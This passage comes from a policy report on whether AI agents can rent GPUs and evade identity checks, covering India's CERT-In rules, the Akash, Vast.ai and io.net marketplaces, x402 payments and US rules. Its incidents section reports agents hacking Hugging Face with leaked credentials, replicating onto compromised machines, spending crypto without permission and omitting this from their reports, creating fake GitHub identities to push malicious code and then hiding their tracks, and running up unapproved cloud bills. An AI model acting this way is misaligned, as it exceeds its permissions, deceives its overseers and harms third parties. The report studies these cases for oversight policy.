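- the dates of the rental and the internet addresses the customer used
- the purpose of the rental
- the ownership of the customer, which matters for companies

They must keep all this for at least five years after the customer leaves, as US banks do with identifying information. Companies must also report security incidents within six hours, and CERT-In can order them to hand over information. Those that don't comply risk punishment.

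CERT-In said it issued the directions because investigators sometimes lacked the information they needed after an attack. With the required records, an investigator who has the internet address of an attacking machine and the time of the attack could find out who was renting it. The directions have no minimum size, so they cover a customer who rents one small server, whom the threshold in Egan and Heim's scheme would leave out.

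India's rules are weaker on refusing customers. CERT-In lists acceptable identity documents for cryptocurrency exchanges, such as passports and voter cards, but it gives cloud companies no such list and doesn't explain how they should validate a name. It also doesn't require them to confirm that the person signing up is the person named, which NIST requires even at IAL1. AWS tells customers in India that they may have to complete additional verification. One AWS guide says Indian customers enter their card's security code and pay two rupees, which AWS later refunds, but this is another check of the card.

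VPN companies objected most, because many promise to keep no records of what their users do. *Comments on New CERT-In Direction*, by the Indian digital-rights lawyers' group SFLC.in, points out that VPN providers did not collect the details CERT-In wanted. Global Voices' *India pushes for storage of private data using technology built for anonymity* (2022) describes the same conflict for services built on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies.

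ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India in 2022. ExpressVPN kept offering Indian internet addresses from servers in Singapore and Britain, so the move had little effect on its users, and CERT-In got no records from it.

According to Legality Simplified, an Indian legal news site, CERT-In postponed the duty to validate customers' details and gave small firms until 25 September 2022 to comply with the directions. The directions require companies to keep their system logs in India, but the official FAQ allows storage abroad if CERT-In can get the logs on request. An article on the legal publishing site Conventus Law noted that the FAQ is only advisory, which leaves companies unsure which version applies.

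There seems to be little public evidence on whether the records have helped solve cases or prevent attacks. The companies that left because of the rules were those whose customers were paying for anonymity. The large cloud companies stayed, and AWS opened a second group of data centres in India, near Hyderabad, in November 2022.

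## Tests and incidents: can agents pass or avoid identity checks?

An agent that needs a rented computer can pass the seller's checks, use somebody else's account, or take a machine without paying for it. Researchers have tested the first only in simulation, but the incidents of 2026 include real examples of the other two.

### A simulated identity check

The most direct evidence is *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025. It measures whether an AI model could spread copies of itself across the internet without human help. AISI divided that ability into four parts: getting the model's parameters, getting money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there. An agent built on an open-weight model can skip the first part. RepliBench has 86 tasks in 20 families of related tasks, although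 AISI's announcement also gives the figure 65.

AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and, where it could, simulated outside companies such as cloud providers and payment processors. It tested seven models and charted the results of the best five. The strongest, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 families. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only one attempt out of 15 still scores about 50%. An agent can easily retry a command that fails on its own machine, but a seller that has rejected nine applications may well reject the tenth.

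Two of the families concern identity. In one, the agent signs up for a simulated AWS account and has to handle codes sent by email and text message. In the other, it has to pass a KYC check under an invented identity. AISI found that the models were good at using cloud providers' websites, starting machines of a suitable size and making cryptocurrency payments, but failed the KYC check completely.

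The check asked for a photograph of a face and a matching photograph of an identity document. AISI does not mention live video, staff involvement or comparison with official records. The models failed mostly because they produced crude documents. AISI expected later models to do much better because image generators had improved since it ran the tests.

Even so, this check was stricter than ordinary sign-up at AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. AISI concluded that without human help, the models would have had great difficulty getting into the traditional financial system. Opening a cloud account requires a payment card from a bank, so in early 2025 the bank's check was probably a bigger obstacle to an agent than the cloud company's.

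An agent without a bank account needs sellers that accept other kinds of payment. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that support themselves, says they would depend on services that take cryptocurrency for model output and computing. It also cites one of the few figures on what agents earn, about $200 in a week for one that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts. That is $29 a day, about 60% of what it costs to run the small Qwen3.8-27B on an H100 at $2 an hour. It is just enough to buy the same model's output for 1,000 steps a day. The money came through a publishing platform, however, so somebody presumably had an account that could receive it.

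### Later tests of replication

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks 11 of the 20 RepliBench task families over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI mentions identity checks and buying computing from a cloud provider as examples of what the tests cover. But it gives no separate score for identity checks and doesn't say whether they are among the 11 families, so the overall rise doesn't show that models had learned to pass them.

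The models were still better at getting computing power and money than at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to machines. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate itself.

There seems to be no newer published score for an identity check, though developers' system cards, which report safety tests of new models, may contain one. The 2025 result is weak evidence that a current model would fail the same check, because several generations of models have come out since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and AISI expected the main cause of failure, poor images, to go away.

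Researchers have continued to test replication, but on machines that the agent doesn't have to rent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 report, describes two such scenarios, neither of which includes a seller or an identity check. In one, an agent has to spread requests among running copies of a model, and the researchers observe whether it can replicate itself in the process. The other adds an automated process that keeps shutting services down to save resources, and tests whether the agent makes copies under that threat.

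Palisade Research, a security research lab, tested whether AI agents could break into computers and copy themselves. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. An agent broke into a remote machine in the test environment, installed the software it needed, copied its model's parameters there and started a working copy, which then moved on to other machines. At least one run used a Qwen 3.6 model, from an earlier version of the series that includes Qwen3.8-27B.

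A small model can run on many of the computers an agent might break into, but few victims would have enough GPUs for Kimi K3. The 81% also comes from targets the researchers set up, and the security of real computers varies widely. Still, an agent that can break into computers has less need to rent them.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

On 26 August, OpenAI published a report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published their own analysis the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their analysis can't confirm what OpenAI reports about earlier or later dates.

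The agents ran on OpenAI's own machines. According to OpenAI, they used Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already exposed on the internet. One agent found 14 of these in a single public dataset and passed them to the others. By using these credentials and exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's software, the agents ran their own programs on 41 of its servers.

An agent also broke into an application hosted by Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing power. The application belonged to one of Modal's customers, and anyone could use it without logging in. The agent used the customer's rented machine as a base for its work on Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. A stricter identity check at sign-up would have made no difference, because the customer was genuine and the agent was an intruder on their machine.

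OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, but these were in a software service on OpenAI's own network.

On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents in a separate test, using a different internal model, obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud systems and used them to create load balancers there. This was the closest the agents came to ordering computing. A load balancer passes traffic from the internet to the machines behind it, and customers rent one much as they rent a server. The cloud provider would have seen a valid order from an established customer, as it would with a lent access key, although nobody had given the agents these credentials.

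In a similar incident on 26 May, an agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential to set up a small web application on the company's hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack. Both events fall outside the dates that METR and Redwood reviewed.

ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, a commentary from October 2026, states that the July agents "bought no compute". They also earned nothing and held no funds, and somebody else had paid for every machine they accessed. OpenAI's account of the attack is consistent with this, as it mentions no rental and no new account with a seller of computing.

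The commentary also argues that nothing technical now prevents an agent from earning money, keeping it in its own wallet, buying computing power and copying itself, and that the only remaining step is for people with signing authority to approve the purchases. AISI's 2025 results suggest this conclusion is premature, because the models were weakest at installing copies and keeping them running. But after Hugging Face shut out the July agents on 13 July, they turned to OpenAI's own systems and carried on until 19 July, so the 2025 results may understate how persistent agents have become.

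Other companies' incidents also involved break-ins. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic traced theirs to test environments mistakenly connected to the internet. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations its models may have affected, in some cases by using exposed credentials.

An OpenAI model also spent cryptocurrency without permission. On 26 June it needed currency for a task on a cryptocurrency test network and couldn't get any through the usual free channels, so it spent from an account whose recovery phrase was public. The currency has no value outside the test network, and the model reasoned that the funds were effectively abandoned. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, the model left the source of the money out of its final report, and OpenAI didn't discover what had happened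 until 25 September. A seller that received real money this way would see a valid payment, so it would have to check the customer as well to notice anything wrong.

### False identities on GitHub

Agents invented people in an incident at AISI. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

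In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. One agent also left behind accounts with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used these accounts.

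In this incident, agents opened accounts under false names, and GitHub's sign-up didn't stop them. But GitHub doesn't normally ask new users for identity documents. The agents ran on AISI's machines, and AISI doesn't report that they rented any others. A GitHub login is enough to begin signing up for Azure, but not to get past its phone and card checks. The incident is therefore good evidence that an agent may invent an identity without anyone telling it to, but we can learn little from it about whether that identity would pass a check.

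AISI notes limits to the result. It doesn't yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, though agents did similar things in runs with correct instructions. AISI had also switched off filters that the publicly available models have.

The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, found the cause and shut everything down within about an hour. GitHub suspended the account the agent had created and worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left behind, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. AISI owned the machines and knew who was using them, but it found the problem by watching network traffic.

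### Agents that use someone else's account or computer

At least one agent reportedly rented machines through its operator's account in 2026. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), an article on a trade news site, describes an agent that was supposed to scan a hobbyists' computer network in May. The agent started five large general-purpose machines on AWS, without a spending limit or anyone's approval, and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. AWS reduced the bill to $1,894, and the operator asked for donations to pay it.

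The bill works out to about $54 an hour per machine, many times AWS's normal price for that type. Most of the bill probably came from other charges, such as network traffic, or else the published details are incomplete.

This is an ordinary case of a lent account, so AWS knew whom to bill. A spending limit would have helped the operator more than any identity check.

Criminals who run agents can avoid paying for computing by taking over other people's systems. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like a poorly protected AI system, and an agent attacked it. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, the agent's operators had authorised it to work for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It looked for exposed AI systems, took them over, stole login details and installed software that mines cryptocurrency.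 The victims paid for the computing and for the models' output. Symantec counted more than 127,000 requests to its decoy but doesn't say how many systems the agent took over.

This agent's operators are hidden, but they did not deal with a seller of computing power. Neither did ROME, the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency on the processors used to train it.

None of these incidents shows an agent opening an account with a seller of computing power under a false identity, and none involves an ownerless agent. This is weak evidence that such cases don't occur, for two reasons. Most of the agents worked for AI developers or testers who had already given them powerful machines, so they had little reason to rent any. Also, these incidents came to light because a victim or the owner of the machines noticed something wrong, and an agent that rented a server under a false identity and paid the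 bill on time might look like any other customer. Some sellers also invite agents to buy from them directly, so an agent may not need a false identity.

### How reliably people apply identity rules

An identity rule also depends on the businesses that have to apply it. The best evidence on how well they do this comes from firms that set up companies for other people. A shell company can hold a bank account and own property in its own name, which makes it useful for laundering money or paying bribes if nobody can trace it to its real owners. International standards therefore require firms that sell shell companies to collect identity documents from their customers.

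In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the firms do this. In 2011 and 2012, they posed as customers who wanted a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. They used 21 invented identities, some with clear warning signs, according to a 2014 post by one of the three on the Global Anticorruption Blog, also titled *Global Shell Games*. They concluded that the existing rules had serious weaknesses.

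Findley, Nielson and Sharman randomly varied the emails to see what would change the firms' behaviour. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reports that mentioning international law had no significant effect. Firms were less likely to follow the rules if the customer offered to pay extra. When the email suggested a risk of corruption, fewer firms replied, but compliance also fell, even though the rules mattered most for these customers.

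Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, ran a similar experiment with 1,639 firms in 176 countries and again found a substantial number willing to break the rules. Firms in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, complied less often than firms in developing countries. Rules may therefore be poorly applied even in countries with strong institutions, such as the United States.

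Egan and Heim wanted sellers of computing power to make sure that a business customer is a legitimate legal entity, but a shell company is one, at least on paper. A cloud company that accepted its registration papers would rely on whatever identification the firm that set it up had asked for. Someone who wants a shell company can also try several of these firms. If, for illustration, one firm in five didn't ask for proper identification, and the firms decided independently, a person who tried ten would have an 89% chance of finding at least one that didn't. A rule for cloud companies would therefore have to cover beneficial owners, as the bank rules do.

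The results apply less well to how large cloud companies treat individual customers. In company formation, an employee reads an email, decides what to ask for, and may be tempted by extra money. Cloud sign-up is mostly automatic, so the system asks every customer for the same things whatever they offer to pay. There are also few large cloud companies, so a regulator could inspect them more easily than thousands of small firms. But an experienced employee might notice an odd customer that an automatic form would miss.

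The experiments also tested whether firms follow an existing rule, but large cloud companies have no general duty in the United States to ask for identity documents, so their short sign-up forms aren't a sign of noncompliance. The researchers recorded what firms asked for by email, not completed sales.

Small resellers of cloud computing are more like the firms in the experiment, since many depend on individual sales and an extra payment could matter to them. The shell-company results suggest that if a rule required these resellers to identify their customers, a fair number would not do it properly unless someone checked.

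## How Akash, Vast.ai and io.net rent out GPUs

On a GPU marketplace, a host owns a machine and a renter pays to use it. A large cloud company owns its machines, opens the accounts, collects the money and can end any rental, so it can refuse any customer. On a marketplace, different parties may do these jobs, and software may do some of them. The companies that run Vast.ai and io.net could close a renter's account. On Akash, a renter doesn't need an account.

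### Renting on Akash with a wallet

Akash keeps its records on a blockchain. Overclock Labs, a Delaware company based in San Francisco, leads development and owns the trademarks and web domains, according to Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, a set of disclosures about crypto projects. A foundation in the Cayman Islands funds community programmes. Upgrades and changes to the network's economic rules require a vote by holders of AKT, Akash's cryptocurrency.

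Akash identifies a renter by a wallet address, a string of characters that begins with "akash1". Each wallet has a pair of cryptographic keys. The holder signs instructions with the secret key, and the network checks the signature with the public one. Wallet software generates both keys without anyone's approval, so a program can have a wallet as easily as a person can. The address shows that the same key signed two orders, but not who holds the key.

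Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes the steps of a rental. The renter writes a deployment file that lists the software to run, the processors, memory and GPUs it needs, and the highest acceptable price. The software comes as a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run on another machine. The renter posts the order to the blockchain with a deposit. The order stays open for about five minutes, and bids from hosts usually arrive within two. When the renter accepts a bid, the blockchain records a lease between the two addresses at a fixed price. The renter then sends the host a detailed specification, and the host downloads the container and starts it, typically within a minute.

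None of these steps involves a name, a phone number or an email address. A host also bids before it receives the renter's specification, so it knows how much computing power the renter wants but not which container it will run.

Akash's blockchain keeps a public record of the order, the lease and the payments. An investigator could use it to trace a harmful machine to a wallet, and then to whoever sent that wallet money, but would find addresses instead of names. Only the host receives the specification, which is not stored on the blockchain. Programs on Akash normally appear at web addresses under the host's domain, so a victim's complaint would probably reach the host first.

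A rental can go through without a person on either side. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* explains that host software bids automatically on any order it can fill. Renters can use a tool that posts an order, waits for bids, accepts the cheapest and starts the container, from one command. Akash Network's *Deploy with akt* presents this as a convenience for developers who release software automatically. Akash also publishes an instruction file that explains how AI agents can do the same, including how to sign orders with a wallet. As with signed orders at AWS, the blockchain record doesn't show which renters are agents.

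### How Akash renters pay

The renter's deposit goes into an escrow account controlled by the network's software, which pays the host from it about every six seconds. If the renter ends the lease early, the rest goes back to the renter's wallet. The minimum deposit is about $5, enough to run one H100 for two and a half hours at $2 an hour. A week would cost $336. When the deposit runs out, the network closes the lease and the containers stop immediately.

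An agent that holds its wallet's secret key can top up the deposit itself. Payment doesn't depend on a card that could expire or a bank that could refuse the charge, so an agent without an owner could keep its machine for as long as it had money. But Akash sends no warning when a deposit runs low, so the agent would have to track the balance.

Akash changed what renters pay with in 2026. They used to pay in AKT or in stablecoins such as USDC, a cryptocurrency meant to stay worth one dollar. Since 23 March 2026, following a vote on what Akash Network calls Proposal 318, they have paid in a credit called ACT, which is worth about a dollar. Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash* sets out the design. The renter hands in AKT, the network takes it out of circulation, and the renter receives

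ACT issued = AKT handed in × price of AKT in dollars.

If AKT costs $1.14, a renter needs about 877 AKT to get 1,000 ACT. The host later converts its earnings back into AKT at that day's price. If AKT has risen to $1.50, 1,000 ACT becomes about 667 AKT, and the other 210 stay out of circulation. The aim was to keep prices steady for renters while making every purchase of computing create demand for AKT.

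The change did not add an identity check. Renters cannot send ACT to each other, but the design allows one wallet to buy credits for another. A company can therefore pay for its employees' computing, and a person can pay for an agent's.

Akash can stop issuing new credit, called ACT, only for all renters at once. It does this when the value of its AKT reserve falls below 90% of the total ACT outstanding. If everyone had bought their credits at the same price and there were no extra reserve, a fall of just over 10% in the price of AKT would trigger the stop. Renters could still pay directly in AKT until the reserve recovered.

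### How a host can refuse a renter or end a rental

On Akash, a host refuses an order by not bidding on it. Host software can hold a whitelist of wallets so that the host bids only on orders from those wallets, according to Akash Network's *Reserved Instances* (2024). Some hosts use the whitelist to keep machines free for a particular customer. It applies to all of a host's machines, and the renter and host have to contact each other to set it up. A host could in principle check its renters' identities and whitelist only those who passed, but it would then lose the orders from strangers that a marketplace is supposed to bring.

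Hosts can also block particular container images (the files from which containers start), according to Akash Network's *Operations*. This lets them refuse software they don't want to run, whoever the renter is.

One host's refusal makes little difference, because an order goes out to all hosts and the renter needs only one to accept. Refusals would matter more for a large model such as Kimi K3. Few hosts are likely to own a machine with eight of the latest GPUs, so a handful of cautious ones might be able to keep the model off the network.

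Most of Akash's checks protect renters from hosts. According to Akash Network, reviewers can audit a host by comparing its equipment with what it advertises and running a long test job, and renters can limit their orders to audited hosts. Akash Network has also proposed replacing the audit with five levels of verification. Hosts at the lowest level would remain unverified. At the next level, an auditor would have to identify who operates the machines from a business registration, a domain name or a digital credential, and at the highest level, only from a business registration. Holders of AKT would approve the auditors, who would have to post a bond that the network could freeze if their findings conflicted.

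The proposal doesn't cover renters, but most of its detailed plan for checking identities on a network without a central operator would work as well for them as for hosts. The difficulty is incentives. Renters want to know whether a host is reliable, so verified hosts can expect more business, but a host that is paid in advance gains little from knowing who the renter is.

A host on Akash can normally end a lease at once, which may be the most useful power anyone there has over a harmful agent. In 2026, Akash weakened this power in some cases. Under Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, a renter can require a notice period of an hour to 30 days, and hosts that do not offer one cannot bid on the order. Once the lease begins, the network rejects the host's attempts to close it until the notice has run out, and the host continues to earn its full price. The notice period is meant to give customers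 time to move their work before maintenance.

The rule has no exception for abuse. A host that discovered it was running a malicious agent could be bound by the network to give a month's notice. The host could still switch off the machine, but doing so would break the agreement recorded on the blockchain, and hosts compete partly on reliability. An agent, or its hidden operator, could therefore get more protection from sudden shutdown than a customer who never asked for notice.

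### The Akash Console

Many Akash customers don't use a wallet. They rent the same machines by card through a website, the Akash Console. The Console was originally for people with wallets, but it began taking cards too because needing a wallet put off ordinary developers. Akash Network's *Console Split* describes how Akash separated card and wallet payments in 2026. The Console now takes only cards and requires an email address and password, or a login from another service. A second application, Console Air, takes only wallets and has "no gatekeeping layer between the user and the chain".

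Card customers accounted for more than 85% of spending on Akash's Console before the split. Their payments can be traced to a bank, as at AWS. The figure excludes renters who use the network directly from the command line, so the card share for Akash as a whole is probably lower.

The Console has become stricter about free trials. People could once try it without signing up or giving a card, according to Akash Network's *Console*. Akash Network's *Billing & Credits* describes a later version that gave $10 of credit to anybody who signed in through GitHub, Google or email. A GitHub login like those that agents created in the AISI incident would have been enough to get the credit, which would pay for five hours of an H100 at $2 an hour. The credit is now $1, and new users must also give a card. Akash Network's *Getting Started* says the card is "for identity verification only" and prevents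 abuse. As with the large cloud companies' sign-up forms, this mostly proves that the customer has a working card.

The Console's history suggests that a seller will tighten its checks when customers abuse free credit. But if the Console refuses someone, or closes an account, that person can get a wallet and place the same order with the same hosts.

### Vast.ai: a company between renters and hosts

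Vast.ai is a company that runs the accounts, machine listings and payments itself, with no blockchain between renters and the hosts who supply the hardware. In *Vast.ai*, an old thread on a machine learning forum, a Vast.ai representative described the business as a small Delaware company, also registered in California, that processes card payments through Stripe. Renters have a contract with the company. Its *Data Processing Agreement*, part of the terms of service, is between the customer and Vast.ai Inc.

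To offer a machine, a host opens an account, accepts a hosting agreement and installs Vast.ai's software. The account can't also be used for renting. The host sets the price and the offer's end date, and has to plan maintenance so that it doesn't interrupt current rentals. When a renter picks a machine, the software starts a container on it.

SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of companies that rent out GPUs, reports that Vast.ai renters can pay by card or through the crypto companies Coinbase and Crypto.com. Vast.ai shows which country a machine is in, lets renters track data centres by ID number and has a "secure cloud" filter. As on Akash, these features help renters judge hosts. Vast.ai doesn't name the businesses behind the machines, and SemiAnalysis would have liked to know more about the hosts.

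There is less evidence on what Vast.ai asks renters. GPUFlow's *How to Rent GPUs Without KYC or Identity Verification* lists it among the marketplaces that don't verify identity, but GPUFlow is a competitor and exaggerates what the large cloud companies ask for, so this is weak evidence. The claim is plausible, but it would not make Vast.ai very different from AWS, which doesn't ask ordinary customers for an identity document either. Paying in cryptocurrency makes a bigger difference, because Vast.ai may then have only an email address and a record of the transfer, without a bank that has identified the customer.

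Vast.ai can refuse a renter much more effectively than any host on Akash can. It can require more information before it opens an account, and if it closes one, the customer loses access to every host. A company like this could adopt an identity check without its hosts' agreement.

Vast.ai would also be essential for tracing an agent. *Section C · Economics & operations*, a personal guide to Vast.ai, notes that most machines come with a public internet address. If an agent attacked someone from such a machine, the victim would see the address of the host, who had only rented out the GPUs. An investigator would then need Vast.ai to look up which account was using the machine at the time. How well the account identified its owner would depend on what Vast.ai had asked for when it was opened.

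The guide also says that the machines have no fast connections to one another. This doesn't affect an agent that runs Qwen3.8-27B on a single card, but Kimi K3 would need one host with a big enough machine, because smaller machines linked over the ordinary internet would be far too slow. According to SemiAnalysis, Vast.ai offers clusters only on request, so a renter who wanted one would have to deal with the company's staff.

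### io.net: one catalogue for many suppliers

io.net is a company too, although it describes itself as a decentralised network. It combines machines from many suppliers into one catalogue and rents them out as containers or virtual machines. A renter picks hardware from the catalogue and doesn't deal with the supplier. Some entries have a location and others, which io.net calls network hardware, have none.

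An io.net renter needs an account and an API key, which does the same job as an access key at AWS. In *iocloud*, the description of its command-line tool, io.net tells users to log in by pasting in a token from its website. They then buy a number of hours in advance and, unlike on Akash, get no refund if they end the rental early. The tool has ready-made settings for popular models, including Qwen3.6-27B, which has as many parameters as the later Qwen3.8-27B. Someone with the token can rent a GPU and start a model of this size with a single command.

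On 25 March 2026, io.net launched Agent Compute, a product for AI agents that is now called Agent Cloud. The press release, which appeared in The Green Sheet's *News From the Wire* (2026), claimed it was the world's first platform on which agents could buy their own computing power "without human intervention". io.net presented identity verification, company logins and approval procedures as obstacles left over from an industry built for humans. BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells blockchain services, reported that Agent Cloud "removes the human entirely" and that agents could authenticate themselves without KYC.

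### Does Agent Cloud work without a human?

io.net's Agent Cloud is a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. An agent connected to it can search for GPUs, get a price, start a machine, check on it, pay for more time and shut it down. In io.net's example, a developer asks a coding agent to find the cheapest set of four H100s and run a program on it.

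All of these actions require an API key. In *What is Agent Cloud?*, io.net tells users to copy their personal key from its website into the agent's settings. If the key is missing or wrong, the request fails, and io.net advises checking it on the website. The instructions were the same in *Agent Cloud*, a version of the page from September 2026. Somebody must therefore open an io.net account before an agent can rent a GPU, whereas on Akash the agent needs only a wallet.

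In the product that io.net documents, an AI agent rents GPUs through an account lent to it. No person has to take part in each rental, which AWS access keys have also made possible for years. The main difference is that an AI model can read the catalogue and place an order without special programming.

The claim about KYC is harder to test because io.net doesn't explain in these instructions what a new customer has to provide. It doesn't reserve accounts for companies, and it may be true that nobody has to show an identity document. Its checks would then be similar to those of an ordinary cloud sign-up, but weaker than if it also asked for a card, since it accepts cryptocurrency.

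An agent with a web browser might also be able to open the account itself, since early 2025 models were already good at using cloud providers' websites in AISI's simulations. Whether a current agent could get an io.net account without human help depends on what the sign-up page requires and whether io.net checks for automated sign-ups. This matters because every later step can work without a person, but no one appears to have published a test.

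io.net keeps the power to refuse. It can cancel a key, close an account or ask customers for more information, and the agent would lose access to all the suppliers in the catalogue. If it wanted to know who was behind its agents, it would only have to change its sign-up page.

### What automatic payment covers

Agent Cloud also accepts payments through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for something as part of an ordinary web request. It is named after 402, the web's standard code for "payment required". Coinbase created the protocol, which joined the Linux Foundation in April 2026 with backing from companies including Google, Visa and AWS, according to MyToken, a crypto news site. In its basic form, the program asks for something, the seller replies with a price and an address, and the program sends a stablecoin payment and asks again. This can work without an account or an API key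 because the seller needs only the payment.

io.net uses it more narrowly. A customer's account holds credits, and x402 comes into play when an agent asks to start a machine or extend a rental and the credits don't cover it. Instead of an error, the agent receives a bill, currently payable in USDC on the Solana blockchain. It pays the bill and repeats the request. The money tops up the account's credits, and the agent still has to present the account's key. x402 therefore replaces the person who would log in and enter a card number, but not the person who opened the account.

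Payments to io.net have to match the bill exactly. In its November 2026 instructions, the company warns that an agent billed 16.04 USDC must not send 16 or 17, because the system could not match the payment to the bill and the customer would have to ask support for a refund. The smallest payment is $1, even if the account is only a few cents short.

Customers can rent for a fixed time or pay as they go. The one gap is that an agent paying as it goes has no tool for adding credits while its machine runs, so its balance may run out. With a fixed-time rental, the agent can keep going by requesting more hours and paying the bill. At $2 an hour, another day on an H100 would cost $48 plus the payment fee.

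An agent with a key and a wallet could in principle keep its machine this way until its money ran out, even if its owner had stopped paying attention.

### Other services built for agents

io.net's launch was not the first of its kind. Hyperbolic, another GPU marketplace, was already advertising tools for agents in April 2025. In Hyperbolic's *AI Infrastructure That Scales for Open-Source Models and Agents*, it claims that agents can work out how much computing they need, choose a machine, complete the rental without human intervention and pay from crypto funds that they control. Hyperbolic reports more than 100,000 developers and over a billion tokens processed a day across its whole network. It gives no number of agents that have rented a GPU.

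Other companies advertise some of the same features:

- ASI:Cloud rents GPUs to anybody who logs in with a wallet, and promises no KYC and $20 of free credit, according to CUDOS (2025), the company that powers it.
- General Compute, a Californian company, sells model output instead of GPU time. Claw Times reports that agents can sign up by themselves and get their own API keys.

MicroDC takes the opposite approach. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) require both renters and hosts to confirm an email address and phone number, upload a government identity document and pass a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. This is stricter than ordinary sign-up at AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. MicroDC is small, and its terms don't prove that it applies them, but they show that an operator can demand identity documents from both sides of the market. The drawback is that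 customers who dislike the check can use a marketplace without one.

Payment and identity may also be combined. In *Everything we launched during Agents Week*, Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, announced wallets that would let agents pay through x402 and prove who they are. A seller could then accept payments from agents and refuse those without an identity, but it would have to choose to do so. The wallet would be useful for tracing only if it led back to a responsible person.

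There is some evidence that agents use x402, but little that they use it to rent GPUs. According to BlockEden.xyz, Coinbase had counted 165 million transactions worth about $50 million, and 69,000 active agents, by late April 2026. The average payment was about 30 cents, which buys nine minutes on an H100 at $2 an hour and is below io.net's $1 minimum. Payments of this size suit data or model output better than GPU rental. In March, Coinbase's own product team said demand for small automatic payments was "just not there yet".

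### Who could refuse a renter

The table compares the ways to rent from the three services. It assumes that a company which runs accounts can also close them.

| How the renter gets the GPU | What identifies the renter | Who could refuse the renter | Who can end the rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, with a wallet | A wallet address | Each host, for its own machines only | The renter, or the host after any agreed notice; it also ends when the deposit runs out |
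| Akash, through the Console | An email address or other login, and a card | The Console, though the renter can switch to a wallet; each host | The renter, the Console or the host; it also ends when the deposit runs out |
| Vast.ai | An account, and a card or crypto payment | Vast.ai, for all hosts | The renter or Vast.ai; the host once its offer ends |
| io.net, including Agent Cloud | An account and an API key | io.net, for all suppliers | The renter or io.net; a fixed-time rental also ends when the paid hours run out |

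## The US rules: customer identification proposed in 2024 and remote access in 2026

No general American law requires sellers of computing power to identify their customers, so an email address and a card, or just a cryptocurrency wallet, can be enough to rent a GPU. The Commerce Department has written two rules that would change this for some customers. The first, proposed in January 2024, would make American sellers verify their foreign customers' identities, but the department does not seem to have finished it. The second took effect on 19 November 2026 and limits how much computing power data centres abroad can provide without a licence to companies from China and other listed countries. Officials wrote these rules with foreign hackers and Chinese AI companies in mind, so their effect on AI agents has to be inferred from the text.

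### Two orders and one proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021. According to National Law Review (2024), its stated reason was that foreign hackers had used rented American computers to harm the US economy through theft. The order told the Commerce Department to propose regulations, which the department would then have to open to public comment and issue in a final version. The order itself did not bind any cloud company. The department began in September 2021 with a request for comments, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), which cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA).

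IEEPA lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest, but it gives no general power over what Americans buy from one another. This is probably the main reason the later proposal covers only foreign customers, although an abandoned agent in the United States could do as much damage as one abroad.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also told the Commerce Department to require reports when a foreigner rents American computers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and to make foreign resellers check their customers' identities. Egan and Heim's scheme, published the same year, would have exempted small customers, whereas the 2021 order covers foreigners who rent even a single cheap server. For an agent that needs between one GPU and a few dozen, only the 2021 order's approach would matter.

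The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, combined the two presidents' orders in one proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

### Which sellers and customers the proposal covers

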